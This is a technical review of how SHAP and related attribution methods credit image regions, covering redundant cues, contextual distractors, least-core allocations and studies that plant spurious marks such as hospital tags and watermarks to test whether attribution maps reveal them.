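Here eₖ is the average effect of adding region i when k of the other regions are visible. On a grid of 49 squares, the effect in the full image, e₄₈, has a weight of 1/49 in the share, the same as e₀, the effect when all the other regions are hidden.

### Two cues when one is enough

Suppose a hospital puts a tag in the corner of each X-ray and stamps its name along the bottom. A classifier outputs 0.9 when either mark is visible and 0.1 when both are hidden. Whichever mark is revealed first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each mark 0.4. But covering the tag alone leaves the output at 0.9, because the name is still visible.

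The output does not fall by the 0.4 that an auditor might expect. The tag is enough to produce the 0.9 by itself, so the test does not show that the classifier ignores it. Conditional SHAP splits credit in the same way between a pixel the classifier uses and a copy it does not use, but here the classifier uses both marks, and marginal SHAP splits the credit too.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used such a case to argue for Shapley's formula. The expression "1 OR 1" equals 1, and hiding either value alone doesn't change that, so a method that hides one value at a time would find no effect for either. If both are hidden, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the result is 1 with probability 3/4. Shapley's formula splits the remaining 1/4 equally, so each value gets 1/8.

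The more copies of a cue an image contains, the fainter each one appears on the SHAP map. Suppose a pneumonia classifier could identify the hospital from any one of 36 squares, much as the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals could. If one square were enough to raise its output by 0.8, and the other squares added nothing more, SHAP would give each square about 0.02. No square would stand out, even though the hospital accounted for the whole prediction.

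Redundancy is common in ordinary photographs too. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) searched 5,000 ImageNet photographs for minimal sets of squares that preserved at least 90% of a network's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such set, even when two sets could share at most one square.

Software that approximates SHAP may also credit both cues for the wrong reason. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) generated pairs of patches in which either patch alone produced the same output as both together. Most attribution methods highlighted both patches. But in a separate test, Deep SHAP also gave a lot of credit to a patch designed to have no effect on the output, so the fact that it credited both redundant patches is weak evidence that it had detected the redundancy.

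### A cue that helps in fragments and hurts in the full image

Suppose a photograph shows a cat's face, its body and a red marker. The table gives a classifier's raw score for "cat".

| Other visible regions | Score without the marker | Score with the marker | Effect of the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Face | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Body | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Face and body | 6 | 5 | −1 |

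The marker's SHAP value is (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5, so the map would show the marker as evidence for "cat", even though removing it from this photograph would raise the score from 5 to 6.

Real networks can behave like this. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. With only part of the photograph visible, the confidence rose to 0.757. Adding some of the remaining pixels lowered it back to 0.6, even though the network also classified those pixels alone as a washbasin. Kelly and Chockler filled the hidden pixels with a constant, which may have contributed to the effect.

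*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) defines a contextual distractor as a region that, when added to the otherwise complete image, lowers the raw score of the class by at least a chosen amount. The predicted class need not change. The definition depends on the class, so a marker that lowers the score for "cat" may raise the score for "dog".

### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues propose sharing credit using the least core instead of averaging effects. The regions' credits still add up to the full image's score minus the score with everything hidden. A group of regions has a shortfall if its total credit is less than the score it would produce if it alone were visible, and the shortfall is the difference. The least core is the set of all allocations that make the largest shortfall as small as possible.

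The cat photograph has a total of 5 to share. If the marker gets m, the face and body get 5 − m between them. They would score 6 without the marker, so their shortfall is 1 + m. The marker would score 2 alone, so its shortfall is 2 − m. Raising m increases the first shortfall and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at m = 0.5. The least core therefore gives the marker the same share as SHAP. The face and body can divide the other 4.5 in any way that gives each at least 1.5.

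*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) describes a game in which the two methods disagree. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors add 5 each. A bonus of 60 applies only when all four useful players are present and both distractors are absent. The four useful players together are worth 100 without the distractors and 50 with them.

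| Method | Useful players | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley's formula | 7, 9, 13, 15 | 3, 3 |
| Least core, as returned by a standard solver | 6, 8, 12, 44 | 5, −25 |
| Least core, smallest sum of squares | 17.5 each | −10, −10 |
| Least core, nucleolus | 13.5, 15.5, 19.5, 21.5 | −10, −10 |

Shapley's formula gives the distractors positive shares because they rarely join when doing so destroys the bonus. The shares also depend on how one draws the regions. If the two distractors formed a single region, it would add 10 in four of its five possible positions and subtract 50 in the last, for a share of −2.

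### What the gap theorem guarantees

Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem treats the distractor as one region and assumes that its average effect never rises as more of the other regions become visible. The theorem covers Shapley's formula and any other average that treats all coalitions of the same size alike. It says that the average exceeds the distractor's share in every least-core allocation by at least

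(average effect − effect in the full image) − largest shortfall

In Kera and colleagues' game with the distractors merged, this is (−2 + 50) − 30 = 18, which equals the difference between the average of −2 and the least-core share of −20. In the cat photograph it is (0.5 + 1) − 1.5 = 0, so the theorem guarantees no gap, and there is none.

The cat photograph illustrates a general limit. By the same balancing argument, the largest shortfall is always at least half the difference between the region's effect alone and its effect in the full image. If the effect falls in equal steps as regions appear, its average lies halfway between those two effects, and the guarantee is zero at best. The theorem guarantees a gap for SHAP only when the effect stays high until most regions are visible and then drops. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the decline in their experiments as nearly linear, although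 they plot it against the score of the visible regions, not their number.

They also prove that the gap shrinks, and can become negative, as the average gives more weight to fuller images.

### The red marker and Salient ImageNet

To test whether the gap appears in practice, Nagarajan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on every dog image, 30% of cat images and no bird images. For each network, they chose 100 correctly classified cat images in which the marker raised the "cat" score when the rest of the visible image showed little evidence of a cat, and lowered it when the evidence was strong. On average, the marker raised ResNet-50's score by 0.351 in the first case and lowered it by 0.373 in the second. The transformer's score rose by 0.917 and fell by 1.331.

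The next table shows the average share of a marker square across the images in which the marker covered enough of at least one square. The Banzhaf value is a variant of the Shapley value in which each other square is visible half of the time.

| Network | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| Vision transformer | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

For ResNet-50, most of the gap disappears when one averages over half-visible images instead of weighting every number of visible squares equally. In another test, which treated the marker as one region, the gap vanished for both networks once enough of the image was visible. When each of the other squares was visible 80% of the time, the average effect was lower than the least-core share by 0.145 for ResNet-50 and 0.093 for the transformer. An auditor who wants to give such markers less credit can therefore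 keep averaging but use images with more squares visible.

The second experiment used Salient ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs annotated to separate the main object from other features. Nagarajan and colleagues selected regions outside the main object whose effect was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones. They found 354 such regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for the transformer, and compared them with 200 randomly placed regions per network that affected the score but did not show this reversal.

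| Network and regions | Shapley | Least core | Regions where Shapley was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, random regions | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| Transformer, distractors | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| Transformer, random regions | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

The random regions make it unlikely that Shapley's formula gives every region more credit. Nagarajan and colleagues caution that they selected the two groups by different criteria, so the reversal may not be the only reason for the contrast.

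The least core still gave the distractors positive shares on average. For example, adding the fire to a partly hidden version of a stove photograph lowered the "stove" score from 9.00 to 7.80. But the fire's share was 3.60 under Shapley's formula and 0.85 under the least core, so it would look like evidence for "stove" on either map.

### Computing and choosing a least-core allocation

A grid of 64 squares has about 18 quintillion coalitions, and the least core sets a condition for each. In the marker experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues used the empty and full coalitions plus a random sample of 6,400, nearly all with about half the squares visible. Their proof relies on the coalition of everything except the marker, but they did not deliberately include it, so the measured gaps do not directly test the theorem.

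Sampling seems to reduce accuracy most in ranking harmful distractors, which is where the least core is supposed to help. Kera and colleagues tested 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players and scored how well each method ranked the distractors as most harmful, where 1 is perfect. With every coalition included, the least-core solution with the smallest sum of squares scored 1.000 and Shapley's formula scored 0.794. With a tenth of the coalitions, the scores fell to 0.879 and 0.546. The least core still scored higher, but a tenth is a far larger fraction than anyone could sample for a photograph.

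The choice among allocations matters too, since the standard solver gave one of the distractors in the six-player game a share of +5. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proves that choosing the smallest sum of squares guarantees equal shares for players with equal effects. But in the six-player game, this rule also gives the same share, 17.5, to useful players that add anything from 6 to 14. The nucleolus, which minimises the largest shortfall, then the second-largest and so on, keeps these players in order of how much they add, but it is slow to compute. In games with 16 players, Kera and colleagues' solver hit a one-hour limit in half of the runs and took an average of 36 minutes in the rest. Their faster approximation took about five seconds but still had to evaluate all the coalitions.

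### Full-image effect or average effect

The most direct way to test whether the classifier relies on a region in a particular photograph is to change only that region. This takes two runs of the classifier, one of which the auditor already has. It would show that the red marker lowers the "cat" score. It also keeps most of the image intact, whereas many of SHAP's coalitions hide nearly everything, so their scores depend heavily on the fill.

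Testing one region at a time, however, misses redundant cues. The classifier uses both the tag and the stamped name, and its output falls only when both are covered. Averaging detects their effect because some coalitions hide both. It can also show how a cue might matter when other evidence is weak, such as when a cat is half hidden behind a sofa, provided the classifier treats a real obstruction much like a fill.

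The average effect is therefore better for finding candidates, and the full-image effect is better for measuring what a candidate does in this image. A share of 0.4 could come from a region that always adds 0.4, or from one that adds 0.8 when shown alone and nothing in the full image. The separate terms e₀ to eₙ₋₁ would distinguish these cases. Software that estimates SHAP values by adding regions in random orders already measures the effects needed to estimate these terms, so it could plot them without extra model calls.

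If a region has a large share but no effect in the full image, an auditor can look for its substitute by covering it together with each of the other regions in turn. On a grid of 49 squares, this takes 48 more runs. This search will miss a cue with three or more copies, because covering any two leaves at least one visible.

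## Experiments with cues planted in the training images

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a classifier uses in an ordinary photograph, so its attribution map can't be checked against a known answer. Experimenters plant a cue to supply one. They add an artificial mark to the training images of one class, train a classifier, and see whether its attribution maps highlight the mark. The red marker on the dog photographs was such a cue.

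### Checking that the classifier uses the cue

A network doesn't have to use a planted cue. The networks that sorted simple figures by colour mostly ignored shape, even though shape predicted the label perfectly. If a map doesn't highlight a planted cue, the map may have failed to show a cue the network uses, or the network may never have learned to use it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, separate these possibilities with a spurious score. They take images that lack the cue and that the network places outside the cue's class, add the cue to each, and count how many the network moves into that class:

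spurious score = images moved into the cue's class / images originally placed outside it

Suppose a hospital tag appeared in training only on hand X-rays of young children. If a network places 200 untagged X-rays in older age groups, and pasting the tag onto them moves 180 to the youngest group, its score for that cue is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of their cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

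The spurious score tests reliance directly, because only the pixels under the tag change. It is coarse, though, since it counts only changes in the predicted class. A tag that raises the score for pneumonia from 0.1 to 0.4 has affected the output but may leave the predicted class the same. A "normal" network may therefore still rely on the tag a little.

Once the experimenters know whether a network uses the cue, they can look for three kinds of failure in its maps:

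- **A missed cue.** The network uses the cue and the image contains it, but the map doesn't highlight it.
- **A false alarm.** The network doesn't use the cue, but the map highlights it anyway.
- **No warning.** The network uses the cue, but the inspected image doesn't contain it, and nothing on the map suggests a problem.

The last failure matters because an auditor who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to pick out tagged X-rays for inspection.

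### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays for assessing arthritis, and photographs of dogs sorted by breed. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on these images.

The study tested four attribution methods, all based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. One method uses the gradient itself. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients averages it over blends of the image and a fill, and guided backpropagation drops negative signals as they pass back through the network. None of these is SHAP, although integrated gradients is closely related to SHAP's Gradient explainer.

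To score a map, they compared it with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. Their similarity index is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for two pictures of random noise. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the average scores for images with the tag. In each cell, the first number is for a network that uses the tag and the second is for a network that doesn't.

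| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first numbers are less encouraging when compared with the second. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely when the network didn't use the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest score in every collection, but its maps of networks that ignored the tag also scored between 0.61 and 0.81. An auditor has only one network, so they get only one number from each pair and can't make this comparison.

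Some of the credit in the second numbers may be legitimate, because a normal network has never seen a tag, and pasting one in could shift its output slightly without changing the predicted class. But this seems unlikely to explain scores nearly as high as those of networks that changed their prediction for at least 85% of images because of the tag.

To test whether the methods fail to warn an auditor about the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without it. They reasoned that an auditor would have no cause to worry if the maps looked alike. In the tag experiments, the similarity between maps was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these three methods gave no warning either, although 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale.

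The conclusion is reasonable, but the low numbers don't support it by themselves. Two networks with different training histories will usually have somewhat different maps, and we would need to know how similar the maps of two normal networks are to tell how much of the difference came from the tag. More importantly, the auditor has no normal network for comparison, and wouldn't know to look for a tag from an unusual-looking map of an untagged hand.

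All four methods did poorly with the background blur, even on images that contained it. Attribution maps, including SHAP's, show only location. If a map highlights the background, an auditor cannot tell from it whether the network uses the scenery, its colour or its blur, however accurate the map is.

A map for the wrong class may fail too. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to compute maps for images that contain the cue and for the class associated with it. This advice is sensible for SHAP as well, but it only helps someone who already suspects a cue.

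*Feature salience*, the 2026 watermark experiment, uses another kind of control. It starts from 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In one version of the collection, a translucent watermark covers part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In another, it appears on half of all images regardless of class, so it isn't associated with the label. The paper concludes, in its title, that a feature's salience drives explanations, not its usefulness for the task. But highlighting the watermark in the balanced collection isn't necessarily a false alarm. Where the watermark covers part of the animal, a network may use the rest of the watermark to work out what lies underneath. The watermark would then be a suppressor that the network uses.

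### Whether people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 ("definitely not" fit for use) to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing.

Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three aids: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV, which measures how strongly the output responds to a concept defined with example images. The table shows the median ratings.

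| Aid | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The maps seem to have made people somewhat less willing to recommend the spurious network, but the typical participant became undecided instead of rejecting it. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV gave it a median rating below 3. One-point differences call for some caution, because people who were warned but saw only predictions rated the spurious network one point higher than the normal one.

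The study did not use SHAP, either with its participants or in its similarity scores, so it is not evidence that SHAP fails. It does give reason to ask whether people would recognise a problem even if an attribution map of any kind displayed it.

### SHAP on confounded chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested SHAP in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained ResNet-50 to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted one of three cues: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, thin bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. The cue appeared on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and on none of the others. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion, so the network scored higher as it relied more on the cue, reaching an AUC of almost 1 at 100%.

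They compared five methods that explain an existing network:

- SHAP's Partition explainer, which splits the image into ever smaller rectangles
- LIME, which also hides regions
- Guided backpropagation
- Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the last convolutional layer
- Gifsplanation, which generates altered versions of the X-ray to show what would change the prediction

They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier whose design makes it produce a map for each disease before it predicts anything.

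Their first measure was the share of the cue's pixels that fell within the highest-scoring 10% of the image. The second was how much a map changed when they added or removed the cue. They calculated both only for images in which adding or removing the cue changed the predicted class, so they knew that the cue affected the prediction in each image they scored.

SHAP came first among the five methods, and Attri-Net did best overall. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a small tag is more likely to fit inside one of SHAP's regions. This is plausible because the Partition explainer needs many narrow rectangles to isolate a thin line that runs down the picture, and it may reach its limit on model calls first. For the bright lines, only Attri-Net's maps made the cue visible to a human reader.

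SHAP ranked below Attri-Net, but the two methods explained different networks. SHAP explained ResNet-50, while Attri-Net explained its own decisions. When the cue was present, SHAP tended to highlight only the cue, whereas Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart. Sun and colleagues point out that the two networks may simply have made their decisions differently. The comparison among the five methods that explained ResNet-50 avoids this problem because the network was the same.

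Their test for false alarms is weaker than their test for missed cues. They expected a good method not to highlight the cue at 0%, because the network had never seen it in training. But they scored only images in which the cue changed the predicted class. The network's output depended on the cue in those images, so an accurate map would have highlighted it. Guided backpropagation scored about the same at 0% as at higher percentages, but for the same reason this is weak evidence against the method. The 2022 study's comparison with networks that ignored the tag is better evidence.

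Sun and colleagues conclude that people checking an existing network for spurious correlations should prefer SHAP. Their experiment supports this well for a compact mark that is present in the image. But a program that knew the cue's location did the scoring, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a radiologist would have spotted the problem. The researchers left tests with people for later work.

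### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

SHAP looked less impressive in an earlier experiment. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animal.

The experiment scored 15 attribution methods against two masks. The first mask gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The second adjusts the first using the attribution map for the same background without the animal. The table gives the average similarity between map and mask for five of the methods over 190 images. Expected gradients is the calculation behind SHAP's Gradient explainer, and VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

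| Method | Background-only mask | Adjusted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Expected gradients | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

KernelSHAP scored lowest of the 15 methods on the adjusted mask, but its margin of error was large enough that it may not have been worse than the next method, at 0.80. The ranking depends heavily on the mask. VarGrad was second from last on the first mask and top on the second. Adjusting the mask by a map of the empty background favors consistent methods, even if they are wrong.

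Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They trained a network on the same pictures and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, animals alone, and both together. The 97% therefore shows that the background was enough for the network to classify the pictures, but not that the network ignored the animal. The masks also leave a hole in the shape of the animal, and a dog's outline is itself informative.

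Given this objection, KernelSHAP's modest score could count in its favour. If either the animal or the background is enough to produce the output, Shapley's formula splits the credit equally between them, as it does for a hospital tag and a stamped name. A map that did this correctly would lose marks for crediting the animal. A spurious score would have helped to settle this, because putting dogs against the sky would have shown how often the background overrode the animal.

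The 2020 paper also included a study with 54 people, who saw gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated-gradients maps but not SHAP. Most of those who judged the network with the spurious background said the maps did not highlight what they expected. Their median ratings were still 2, 2 and 3 out of 5, and some recommended the network.

### Making the cue the only way to succeed

Zhou and colleagues designed an experiment in which a network can't do well without using the planted cue. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that networks easily confuse. They then kept each photograph's label with probability r and otherwise replaced it with the label of the other species in the pair.

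At r = 0.5, this amounts to choosing each photograph's label by coin toss, so the bird no longer predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues then added a cue to every photograph with one of the two new labels. A network that reaches nearly 100% accuracy on new images must be using the cue. For any r of at least 0.5, a network's expected accuracy without the cue cannot exceed r.

The five cues were a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a vertical stripe with altered colours and a stripe of random pixels. The network could also use the absence of a cue as evidence for the other label. The researchers therefore counted credit as correct if it fell anywhere in the region where the cue could appear, even in photographs without the cue.

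They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks at r = 0.5 and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. They made maps for these networks with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP's Gradient explainer, which used the entire test set as background images. They then measured the share of each map's total credit, ignoring signs, that fell within the cue's region. Ideally, this share would be close to 100%.

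No method consistently came close to the ideal. SHAP did best, with an average score of 69% for regions covering 40% of the image. A map that spread its credit at random would score 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between chance and a perfect score. Its success varied widely between cues. The credit SHAP gave the watermark rose steadily as the network became more accurate during training, but the trend was slight or erratic for other cues and other methods.

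The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so in an audit, a map of an unmarked photograph could mislead people about why the network made its decision. SHAP also assigned more importance to watermarks in larger type, although networks trained on images with small watermarks relied on them too. Zhou and colleagues remark that people most need help finding the less visible cues.

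The missing 31% may not all be error. Pixels outside the cue's region can contribute to the network's high accuracy if they act as suppressors, although Zhou and colleagues argue that they cannot. For example, some photographs are dark to begin with, so a network could better detect whether someone has darkened the centre by comparing it with the border. SHAP would then be right to give the border credit. Ignoring signs also makes many small random errors across the rest of the image add up instead of cancelling.

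### A range from the Shapley axioms

When r is above 0.5, the bird and the cue both carry information, and there is no single correct division of credit. Zhou and colleagues instead derive a minimum share for the cue by applying Shapley's formula to accuracy. Let M be the region with the cue, O the rest of the original photograph, and a(·) the network's expected accuracy when only the named parts are available. The values of the two parts are

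- v(M) = ½ [ a(M) − a(nothing) + a(both) − a(O) ]
- v(O) = ½ [ a(O) − a(nothing) + a(both) − a(M) ]

With nothing available, the accuracy is 0.5. For a perfect network, a(both) is 1, and a(M) is also 1 because the cue reveals the label. The accuracy with O alone is at most r. If r is 0.8, then:

- v(M) is at least ½ (1 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.8) = 0.35
- v(O) is at most ½ (0.8 − 0.5 + 1 − 1) = 0.15

The two values add up to 0.5, so the cue's share is at least 0.35/0.5, or 70%. The same calculation for any r gives a minimum share of 1.5 − r. This minimum falls from 100% when the bird is useless to 50% when the labels are unchanged.

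Zhou and colleagues trained another 120 networks, using six values of r. SHAP's credit for the watermark clearly declined as r rose. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range for the watermark, but only in photographs that contained it. No method, including SHAP, showed this pattern for the other cues. The researchers find this troubling for SHAP because it is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

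However, the range is a questionable standard for SHAP when r is high. Zhou and colleagues compute a(M) by averaging over all images that look the same in region M. Every image with a watermark has the same label, so a(M) is 1 for any perfect network, whether or not it uses the watermark. The conditional value function works the same way, so it gives credit to a feature the network doesn't use if that feature duplicates a cue the network does use.

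When r = 1, the bird alone determines the label, so a network that looked only at the bird would be perfect. The range would still require at least 50% of the credit to go to the watermark. A marginal SHAP map of that network would correctly give the watermark no credit and fall outside the range. Zhou and colleagues call the result for a(M) somewhat counterintuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. The problem disappears at r = 0.5, where a perfect network has to use the watermark, so the 69% is a better guide to SHAP's accuracy than how SHAP performs against the range.

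### Information that people overlook

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replies to the negative results, in part by examining the similarity scores in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study. As a test, Cardozo and colleagues made up a perfect attribution method, which highlighted exactly what each network used, and a useless one, which produced pure noise. On images with the cue, the perfect method scored 1.000 for resemblance to the ideal map and the useless one scored 0.965. On the measure of whether a map gives warning, they scored 0.991 and 0.996 respectively. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random pictures, so the similarity index seems to depend strongly on how the noise is scaled and how much of the ideal map is blank.

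Cardozo and colleagues replaced the index with a second classifier, which predicts from an attribution map whether the map came from a network that uses the cue. The score is the proportion of correct predictions, so 0.5 means that the maps contain no usable information. For each cue, they trained 100 networks to use it and 100 not to. They then trained the second classifier on the maps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the maps of the remaining 30.

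The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and each cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table shows the proportion of guesses from attribution maps that were correct.

| Cue | All images | Cue's class, cue present | Cue's class, cue absent | Other classes, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.902 | 0.837 | 0.590 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.958 | 0.901 | 0.689 |
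| Noise | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.857 | 0.610 |

Surprisingly, the third column shows that a map usually revealed the network's reliance on the cue even when the image didn't contain it, as long as the image belonged to the class that the cue normally accompanied. One plausible reason is that such a network checks the place where the cue should be. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that maps often contain much information about spurious cues that people can't see.

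This fairly corrects the claim that the maps are uninformative, but it helps an auditor less than it seems to. The second classifier had been trained on maps from 70 networks that relied on the cue in question. Anyone who could produce those networks would already know the cue, and could calculate the spurious score without maps by pasting the cue into some images. The results also come from drawings of simple shapes, where maps have far fewer legitimate reasons to vary than they do on chest X-rays.

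### Finding a cue that the inspected image lacks

More recent work has tried other ways to deal with absent cues. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, looked for the cue in the training images instead. They trained ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no squares, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows.

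For one of these mistakes, a Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint of the cause. Bacha and George's method has two steps:

1. For each training image, they calculate how the network's internal weights would have to change to reduce its error on that image, and do the same for the test image. The more closely the two changes point in the same direction, the more the training image supports the correct answer on the test image.
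2. They then calculate how sensitive this agreement is to each pixel of the training image, and draw the result as a map *of the training image*.

The most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares. When Bacha and George added the square to a larger proportion of the sheep images, the network relied on it more and the maps assigned it more importance.

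They also checked the maps without a planted cue, using small photographs of everyday objects. They kept only the most important 10% of a training image's pixels, trained the network on those pixels for one more step, and measured its error on the test image. The error fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70% of the pixels. The method needs the training images and the network's weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

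In Bacha and George's example, Grad-CAM doesn't reveal that a cue is absent. They say the same of methods that analyse only the test image, but they didn't test SHAP, which can fill hidden pixels from other images. If some of those images have a red square, the empty corner gets a negative share for "sheep", like the black corner of the untagged X-ray. SHAP may therefore reveal a missing cue when the background images come from the training collection, though Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a missing cue will often be harder to see than one that is present.

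### Pooling maps from many images

An auditor can also look for a pattern across a whole collection of images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) planted a watermark on photographs of zebras, varied the proportion of training images that carried it, and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. It divided the pictures into 12 kinds of segment, ranked them by average credit, and compared the watermark's rank with its effect on accuracy. It assigned credit using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network, rather than SHAP.

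When 25% of the training images had the watermark, its average rank was already about 2.3, although it changed the network's accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. As the proportion grew, the effect on accuracy rose to 50 points, which meant that the network relied entirely on the watermark, but the rank improved only to about 1.5. Pooled maps can therefore reveal a cue before accuracy figures do, but a high rank is a poor measure of how *much* a network relies on the cue.

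*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that adds a comparison an auditor can't make with a single network. It ranks image regions for three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as the hospital. If the corner ranks high for the network under test and the hospital network but low for the balanced one, it is a good candidate for a shortcut. The cue doesn't have to be visible to people, and the method works with any type of map, including SHAP. But someone has to suspect the attribute and have labels for it.

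### Tests with known answers from 2026

The newest benchmarks aim to find which parts of an image a network uses by changing the image, rather than assuming that the network uses the planted cues. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses black-and-white silhouettes of artificial birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. It removes one part at a time and takes the drop in the network's output as that part's true importance. The altered images aren't off-manifold, because the training images also include birds with missing parts.

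The experiment compared six methods on a ResNet-50 network. The first score measures how similar a method's map is to the pixels' true importance, and 1 is a perfect match. The second measures how well the map separates important pixels from the others, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Similarity | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
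| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

KernelSHAP ranked second on separation but fifth on similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that KernelSHAP and LIME both used regions that followed the outline of the bird. Both methods therefore assigned little importance to the background, but often failed to identify which part of the bird mattered.

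The experiment put KernelSHAP at a disadvantage in two ways. KernelSHAP had only 25 coalitions per image, probably too few for a good estimate, while LIME had 1,500 altered images. The benchmark also compares each map with the effect of removing one part from the otherwise complete image. Even exact SHAP values needn't match that effect when, for example, the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species. The benchmark is a fair test of whether a map predicts the effect of a single change, but a low score doesn't show that KernelSHAP miscalculated the SHAP values.

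In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) go back to planting cues in the images. They drew six kinds of shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and used the same range of scenes for every class, so the background didn't predict the label. Convolutional networks and vision transformers learned to identify the shapes with about 99% accuracy. The researchers made maps with ten methods, including KernelSHAP, but used the planted shapes mainly to test other rules for scoring maps, not to rank the methods.

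Their most useful finding for an auditor is that average drop, a popular scoring rule, is easy to fool. The rule keeps the highlighted pixels, fades out the rest, and measures how much of the network's confidence disappears. A map with the same medium value at nearly every pixel scored about as well as real attribution maps, although it contained no information about the network. Of the rules they tested, average drop agreed least with the known answers.

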